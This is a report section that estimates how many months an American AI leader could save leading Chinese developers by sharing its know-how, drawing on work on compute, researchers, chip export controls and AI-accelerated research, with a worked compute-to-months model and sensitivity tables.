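A laggard could avoid depending on the leader by inventing better methods itself. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much compute this takes. He listed 36 improvements to pretraining that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used, then added up the compute in the experiments that introduced each one. The inventors of the Transformer used one machine with eight GPUs to perform about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, which is a hundred-thousandth of the estimated compute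 for DeepSeek's R1. Eight NVIDIA H100 chips would have been enough to develop about half of the 36 improvements. Nine needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics, though some of them needed a short test on many chips.

Barnett concludes that export controls on chips are unlikely to slow rival countries' progress on algorithms. But his figures leave out failed experiments, later checks at larger scale, and closed laboratories' unpublished work. Computing requirements also grew 2.5-fold a year among discoveries that needed substantial computation, and by 2028 the typical discovery would need about 1,000 H100s.

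Epoch AI doubts that developers with little compute can out-invent those with a lot. It accepts that having little compute pushes these developers to be more efficient, and that they can try risky ideas because a failed run costs them less. But AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so a company with ten times the compute can test far more ideas. It can also pay for the best researchers. OpenAI and Google, which both have a lot of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws (the rules that relate performance to compute) and reasoning models.

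Barnett and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to, because a new idea may cost much less to demonstrate than to test well enough to rely on. A developer about to spend three months on a training run has to know which of a hundred promising ideas still work at that scale, and how they work together. Barnett's method counts the first demonstration, while most of a laboratory's spending probably goes to choosing among ideas. DeepSeek shows that a company with limited compute can invent useful methods, though that is still far from inventing faster than OpenAI and Google combined. Five of the 17 improvements Barnett listed for DeepSeek-V3 were DeepSeek's own, although he warns that developers tend to cite themselves.

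A leader's record of what worked at scale would be valuable for the same reason. Chinese companies have been unable to learn enough of this from published papers and gossip. Epoch AI reports that MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs.

### Chinese researchers

China is the obvious example of a capable laggard, and its researchers are its greatest strength. More than half of the world's top AI researchers earned their undergraduate degrees there, according to 80,000 Hours, and a growing number stay to work. Some prominent people have returned from the United States, including Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, and Yao Shunyu of Tencent.

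However, few researchers return. In a study Qian cites, 87 of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at one in 2025. Researchers of Chinese origin made up over a third of the top AI researchers in the United States that year.

Pay is one reason researchers stay in the United States. Qian puts Chinese salaries at roughly an eighth of American ones, while Epoch AI found only a twofold difference for junior researchers. Both could be right if the gap is larger for senior staff. Researchers also have less freedom to try out ideas where chips are scarce, so the compute shortage makes it harder to hire people as well as to train models.

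Chinese companies are also small. At the end of 2025 DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic. A company of that size can absorb a recipe, as R1 showed, but it has fewer people to adapt code, build practice environments and run experiments at once. According to Qian, China's industry for specialised training data is at a very early stage, and Chinese developers still buy data and practice environments. Giving them these would therefore save them money and staff time, but would probably teach them less than giving them recipes.

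### Chinese chips

A lack of chips limits Chinese developers much more than a lack of people does. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. American developers have only about 16 times as much to use as Chinese developers, because China gets so many of its chips from American companies. By the end of 2027, American chips will provide about two thirds of China's AI computing power.

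In January 2026 the US government allowed NVIDIA to sell China the H200, one of its best chips, but Beijing told Chinese companies to hold off on buying it to protect China's own chip industry. Instead, they bought more than a million NVIDIA graphics cards, which are meant for games and design and fall just within the export limits. Others smuggled restricted chips. One network moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth, sometimes by replacing NVIDIA's labels with those of an invented brand.

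Chinese companies rely most on renting chips abroad. American rules stop NVIDIA from selling them its best chips but, according to 80,000 Hours, don't stop them from renting the same chips in another country. Most of the rented chips are in Malaysia and Singapore, though ByteDance also uses a cluster in Norway. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data, because sending the data over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. Governments can close such routes quickly. After Malaysia began requiring permits to export AI chips, Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

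Huawei designs the main Chinese alternative. China lacks advanced lithography machines and can't make enough of the very fast memory that AI chips need. American rules have banned sales of that memory to China since December 2024. Only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 contain Chinese-made memory, and for the rest Huawei depends on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, which makes it easier to run less efficient chips, but Qian points out that electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips.

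The type of chip also affects how useful a leader's code would be. Code written for NVIDIA chips would need few changes to run on rented NVIDIA chips. To run it on Huawei chips, engineers would have to rewrite the parts that control the hardware, then work out again how to divide a model among the chips, because that depends on the chips' memory and connections. Tupolev's engineers overcame a similar mismatch with American sheet metal, and China's best AI engineers could probably overcome this one, but it would take some time, and the leader's engineers could help little unless they also knew Huawei's chips.

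### Tacit knowledge in AI laboratories

Leading AI companies pay enormous sums for experienced researchers and poach them from one another. This suggests that code and documents don't contain everything the companies value, even though the product is software and engineers can log every setting of a training run. But the companies may be paying for talent rather than for what the researchers learned in their last job.

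The 41-fold spread in efficiency among models from the same developer is another hint that developers lack a complete and reliable recipe, because such a recipe would presumably give more even results. But some of the spread is deliberate, because companies tune certain models for particular tasks, and some is error in the data.

METR's account of Anthropic is more suggestive. METR writes that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very unsure how to read it. McCandlish said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up their work. A company that isn't sure what is driving its progress can't write complete instructions for repeating it. The TEA laser developer who had four contradictory theories of his own device had the same difficulty.

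Anthropic's redactions suggest that outsiders can use some written know-how, since the company would have had little reason to hide written evidence that nobody else could use. Meta's logbook likewise recorded some hard-won experience in a form others could read. This evidence is thin, and none of it shows how many months a laggard would save by hiring a leader's staff instead of reading its documents.

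### AI that does research

Researchers increasingly hand parts of their work to AI agents, which could change how fast laggards catch up. METR concluded that in October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) quotes METR's findings, in which it was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the speed-up, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*

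Outsiders can't check that figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it, and the acceleration is clear only if one includes three models that Anthropic has not released. But Anthropic seems to agree about the general scale. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that Anthropic said in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is roughly a doubling of pace caused by AI. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

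OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives more modest figures. It estimates that agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 35 percent of those that involved launching one. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that AI is far less capable in real research than benchmark-based forecasts suggest. His argument doesn't contradict METR, because agents that fail at most long tasks can still save researchers a lot of time. METR was told that AI had so far helped mainly as an assistant.

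The effect on a laggard depends on whether it gets the same help. Suppose it is seven months behind when the leader doubles its pace, and its own models double its pace once they match the ones the leader had then. The lag stays at seven months, but each month now brings twice as much progress, so the difference in capability doubles. If the laggard never speeds up, the lag grows to nine and a half months after a year, and the laggard would need 19 months at its old pace to reach the level the leader has by then.

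How much AI help a lab can give its researchers depends largely on how many chips it has. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. That is $600,000 over 250 working days, well above the roughly $350,000 a year that Epoch AI estimates a junior research scientist earns at OpenAI or Anthropic. The real cost to OpenAI is lower than the list price, but a laggard with a sixteenth of the compute could not give its staff nearly as much help. When asked what they would give up to keep their AI agents for three months, OpenAI's researchers gave a median answer of 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its staff.

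AI agents also make weights more valuable to a recipient. The weights of a model that can do research would give a laggard some of the labour it needs to build the next model. Recipients of earlier technologies, such as the B-29 or the blast furnace, got no such help. The model might also explain methods that the recipient's engineers had never used. It could not supply the leader's unpublished results unless they were in its training data, and the recipient would need chips to run the model and its experiments.

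It is uncertain how much a shortage of chips would hold such a laggard back. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that Anthropic's doubling of pace rules out the strongest claims that research can't speed up without more compute. He still thinks compute could become the bottleneck later, particularly if much of the progress comes from methods that work only at large scale. A laggard with far fewer chips would probably hit that bottleneck first.

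## A worked estimate of what full sharing would be worth

If an American AI leader shared all its know-how with the leading Chinese developers and kept doing so, it would probably shorten their lag by two to four months. This estimate is this report's own calculation, not a published result, and its inputs are uncertain. In the calculation, the recipient has strong researchers, a sixteenth of the leader's compute and a lag of about 6.5 months. The leader shares its recipes, code, data and advice but not its model weights, which are a separate case.

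### Turning compute into months

Suppose the leader has $R$ times as much effective compute as the laggard, and its effective compute grows by a factor of $G$ a year. The lag is the time the leader took to grow $R$-fold, which in months is

$$L = 12\,\frac{\ln R}{\ln G}$$

The Institute for Progress estimates that a 16-fold compute advantage is worth 13 months, which makes $G$ about 13. That growth comes from more chips as well as better methods. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, chips account for the remaining factor of 4.3.

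Tripling is a cautious assumption. Mertens and colleagues measured 7.5-fold shared progress over about 20 months, or roughly 3.5-fold a year. Their mathematics test gave 11-fold, or about 4.4-fold a year. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to 60-fold.

With $G$ at 13, each doubling of effective compute is worth 3.25 months, whether it comes from chips or from methods. A lag of 6.5 months means that $R$ is 4. Chinese developers have a sixteenth of the leaders' chips but perform as if they had a quarter. The table shows what would happen if shared know-how made them more efficient while the leaders' efficiency stayed the same.

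| Laggard's efficiency rises | Leader's remaining advantage ($R$) | Lag | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 | 6.5 months | 0 |
| 1.5-fold | 2.7 | 4.6 months | 1.9 |
| Twofold | 2 | 3.3 months | 3.3 |
| Threefold | 1.3 | 1.3 months | 5.2 |
| Fourfold | 1 | None | 6.5 |

### How large the gain could be

The evidence on developers' efficiency doesn't settle which row is right. Mertens and colleagues' coefficients for all 809 models imply that OpenAI was 4.6 times as efficient as DeepSeek, and Anthropic 3.8 times. Their coefficients for only the major developers' models imply ratios of 1.9 and 1.7, and those for the larger half of these models imply 4.2 and 2.4. The margins of error are wide in all three.

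A fourfold gain is unlikely because sharing can at best make the laggard as efficient as the leader. With equal efficiency and a sixteenth of the chips, the laggard would still be 13 months behind. It is only 6.5 months behind now because of other advantages, mainly distillation (training on the leader's outputs). To catch up, it would have to be a quarter as efficient as the leader today, receive all the know-how it lacks, and keep the full benefit of distillation.

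Some of that benefit would probably overlap with the recipe's. Part of a leader's recipe is how to produce good practice problems and worked solutions, and a developer that distils the leader's model already has many of the solutions. Suppose the full recipe would double the laggard's efficiency, but half of that gain (on a logarithmic scale) duplicates what distillation has supplied. The recipe then raises efficiency 1.4-fold and saves 1.6 months instead of 3.25.

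If distillation matters less than the Institute for Progress thinks, as Interconnects suggests, Chinese developers must already have other good methods, and a leader's recipe would again add less. The recipe would be worth more to a developer that could no longer distil, because it would replace some of what distillation had provided.

A gain of 1.5-fold to 2.5-fold is therefore a reasonable guess, and it gives the estimate of two to four months.

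### Training runs, debugging and different chips

A laggard can't benefit from a recipe until it has trained a model with it, which takes about three months by Epoch AI's estimate. How much this delay matters depends on how recent the shared methods are.

If the leader shares research in progress, both sides can start training at the same time, and both have to wait for it to finish. The laggard falls behind only because of the extra time it spends on setup and debugging. At threefold growth a year, each extra month reduces the time it saves by about 0.4 months, so with one month of debugging, a twofold gain saves it 2.8 months.

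If the leader shares only the recipe for a model it has just released, that recipe is already at least one training run old. If the laggard needs a month to debug, its first model comes out four months after the handover, and the shared recipe saves it only 1.5 months.

Different chips would add to the delay. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that DeepSeek is moving its software from CUDA, which runs on NVIDIA chips, to CANN, which runs on Huawei's. If adapting the leader's code took another three months, handing over a released model's recipe once would save about a week. The three months are a guess, and much of the work would carry over to the next recipe.

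### One handover or continuous sharing

If the leader's efficiency triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months, so a laggard that is half as efficient is using methods 7.6 months old. A single handover gives the laggard now what it would otherwise have learned over the next 7.6 months from papers, new staff and its own experiments. If those sources stay the same, it learns little from them during that time, and then its lag is back to 6.5 months. Continuous sharing preserves the saving for as long as the sharing continues.

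The Nelson-Phelps model gives a similar answer but a more gradual decline. A catch-up rate of 0.85 a year fits a lag of 6.5 months when the frontier grows 13-fold a year. The table compares a single transfer that brings the laggard up to the frontier with a permanent doubling of its catch-up rate to 1.7.

| Months after sharing starts | Lag after one complete transfer | Lag with the catch-up rate doubled |
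|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6.5 months |
| 3 | 2.6 months | 5.0 months |
| 6 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 12 | 6.1 months | 4.3 months |

This comparison overstates the benefit of a single transfer, since know-how alone would not make up for the laggard's missing chips. Even so, continuous sharing is better after about six months. The laggard loses nearly all of its gain from the single transfer within a year, whereas the laggard in the earlier Nelson-Phelps example, where the economy grew slowly, kept more than half for a decade.

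To halve the lag to 3.25 months, the laggard would have to triple its catch-up rate, to about 2.6 a year.

A single transfer would do more lasting good if it also taught the laggard's researchers to find better methods themselves, as Soviet training did for Chinese steelworks. The leader's records of failed experiments and time with the people who ran them would probably help more with this than finished code.

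### Sharing the weights as well

Sharing the weights of the leader's best model would cut the lag to zero on the first day. If the leader then shared nothing more, the lag would grow by a month every month until the laggard built a better model itself. That would take 6.5 months at the laggard's previous pace, but scaling01's forecasts for Moonshot and Zhipu suggest closer to nine.

The laggard could also use the weights as a teacher model. It would see all the reasoning, and the leader would have no account to block. This would preserve the benefits of distillation for a while, though they would decline as the model aged.

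Weights are of limited use without enough chips to run them. Kimi K3's developer released the model's weights to everyone, but the files take up about 1.56 terabytes. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla lists 64 or more AI chips for running it. Mozilla describes the model as open but says most of those who have it can't run it.

### More chips, or a weaker recipient

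Doubling the laggard's chips saves 3.25 months, as does doubling its efficiency. The savings add, so doing both would close the gap. Losing half its chips would cancel out a twofold gain in efficiency. Tom's Hardware's projection that restrictions on chips and distillation could increase the Chinese lag to nine months implies an $R$ of 6.8, which in the formula is equivalent to losing about 40 percent of effective compute.

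A developer with a hundredth of the leader's effective compute, such as a national laboratory in a middle-sized country, is 21.6 months behind. Doubling its efficiency still saves 3.25 months, but that is only 15 percent of its lag. If its staff can use only half of the improvement, it saves 1.6 months and remains 20 months behind. Even that saving may be optimistic, because the formula assumes that the recipient can complete a large training run.

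### AI-driven research

If AI doubled the pace at which the leader improved its methods, the leader's efficiency would grow ninefold a year instead of threefold, doubling every 3.8 months. The laggard would need four months, including a month of debugging, to train a model using the recipe for the leader's newly released model. By then the recipe would be out of date, so a single handover would be worth nothing.

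Continuous sharing would still help. Each doubling of the laggard's efficiency would save only 2.3 months, but each of those months would represent more progress.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an extreme case in which AI systems go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field within 18 months. The second half of that progress takes about three months, so a laggard three months behind when the leader finished would be only halfway through it. The 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and are not a measurement.

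### Which input matters most

The table starts from continuous sharing that doubles the laggard's efficiency and saves 3.3 months, then changes one input at a time.

| Input | Range tested | Months saved |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency gain from the leader's know-how | 1.2-fold to fourfold | 0.9 to 6.5 |
| Yearly growth of the leader's effective compute | 260-fold to 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.5 |
| Share of the gain that the recipient can use | Half to all | 1.6 to 3.3 |
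| Time spent on debugging and adapting code | Four months to none | 1.5 to 3.3 |
| Duration of sharing | One handover to continuous | 0 to 3.3 after eight months |
| Laggard's chips | Half to double | 3.3, leaving a lag of 6.5 to 0 |
| Lag before sharing | 4.4 to 9 months | 3.3, leaving a lag of 1.1 to 5.8 |

The months saved depend most on the size of the efficiency gain, which is also among the least certain inputs. After about eight months, whether the leader is still sharing matters at least as much. Chips largely determine whether the gap closes, though they don't change how many months the know-how saves.

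The slow end of the growth range uses the upper end of Astral Codex Ten's conversion, in which a tenfold compute advantage is worth two years. Each doubling is then worth 7.2 months, so a twofold gain would more than close the gap. The fast end assumes that efficiency grows 60-fold a year. A lag of 6.5 months would then imply an $R$ of 20, which is more than the whole difference in chips. This is hard to reconcile with the other figures, because it would mean that Chinese developers get less out of each chip than American ones even with the help of distillation.

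### Objections to the estimate

The observed lag depends heavily on the benchmark. In July, scaling01 fitted trends to two indexes using the same method and found Chinese models 2.9 months behind on Artificial Analysis's index and 6.1 months behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Doubling the laggard's efficiency would close the smaller gap and leave 2.8 months of the larger one. scaling01 prefers the Epoch index because Artificial Analysis's index gives more than half its weight to agents and short programming tasks, which makes that index a better guide to everyday usefulness than to general ability.

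Mozilla's figures are more favourable to the laggards. According to the second Tom's Hardware article, Mozilla estimates that the best open models, many of them Chinese, are 4.4 months behind closed ones in the length of task they can complete, and that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months with no extra help. But scaling01 found no crossover on the Epoch index, and Mozilla's chief technology officer has described its report as partly advocacy.

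The measured lag may also be too short, because distillation can inflate a model's scores on particular tests and because the measure leaves out unreleased American models, which ChinaTalk estimates would add about two months. If the true lag is nearer nine months, a twofold gain would still save 3.3 months but leave the laggard almost six months behind.

Another objection is that many methods save less compute at smaller scale, as research cited by Fogelson and colleagues found. Suppose a set of such methods doubles the leader's efficiency, and its benefit grows with the 0.2 power of compute. A laggard with a sixteenth of the leader's compute gains only 1.15-fold, which saves about three weeks. With a power of 0.1, it gains 1.5-fold and saves nearly two months. This objection lowers the estimate more than any other, but it applies only to methods whose benefit depends on scale. Fogelson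 and colleagues also note that some innovations are specific to one company's combination of models, hardware and software, so they might not transfer at all.

### Comparison with published estimates

Most published estimates, such as ChinaTalk's and Saif Khan's, measure what Chinese developers already gain from American ones, not what further sharing would add. Epoch AI comes closer to addressing further sharing. It doubts that copying the leaders' innovations, even on top of distillation, could fully make up for a tenfold difference in compute, which is worth 10.8 months in the formula. This agrees with the estimate that full sharing would leave some gap.

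Gan's model comes closest to estimating the same quantity. It adds the laggard's own research to a Nelson-Phelps equation:

$$\text{laggard's progress} = \text{own research} + \delta \times \text{gap}$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of the capability gap that closes each month because knowledge spreads from the leader. Gan finds that $\delta$ is 10.6 percent and that the leader's knowledge initially accounts for 81 percent of the laggard's progress. If the leader stopped advancing, the laggard would need 12 months to make up a six-month lag, since it would have less to learn as it got closer.

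In a simpler version with constant speeds, the gap settles at the size where the laggard advances as fast as the leader. By this reference's calculation, doubling $\delta$ halves that gap, which cuts a six-month lag to three months. That three-month saving is close to the 3.25 months saved by a twofold efficiency gain, but the two results are not independent because both start from a lag of about six months.

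The 81 percent is also an estimate, which Gan derived from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a laggard four to eight months behind would need about 12 months to catch up with a halted leader. In the constant-speed version, a four-month lag implies that 94 percent of the laggard's progress comes from the leader, and an eight-month lag implies 58 percent.

Gan's laggard also seems too weak to represent the leading Chinese developers. At the same level of capability, it does its own research at 13 percent of the leader's pace. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so 13 percent corresponds to having about 1/58 of the leader's compute. With 1/16 of the leader's compute, the laggard would work at 25 percent of the leader's pace and depend less on the leader's knowledge.

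Gan's results also confirm how much compute matters. A laggard six months behind would catch a halted leader in 4.4 months instead of 12 if it had as much compute as the leader.
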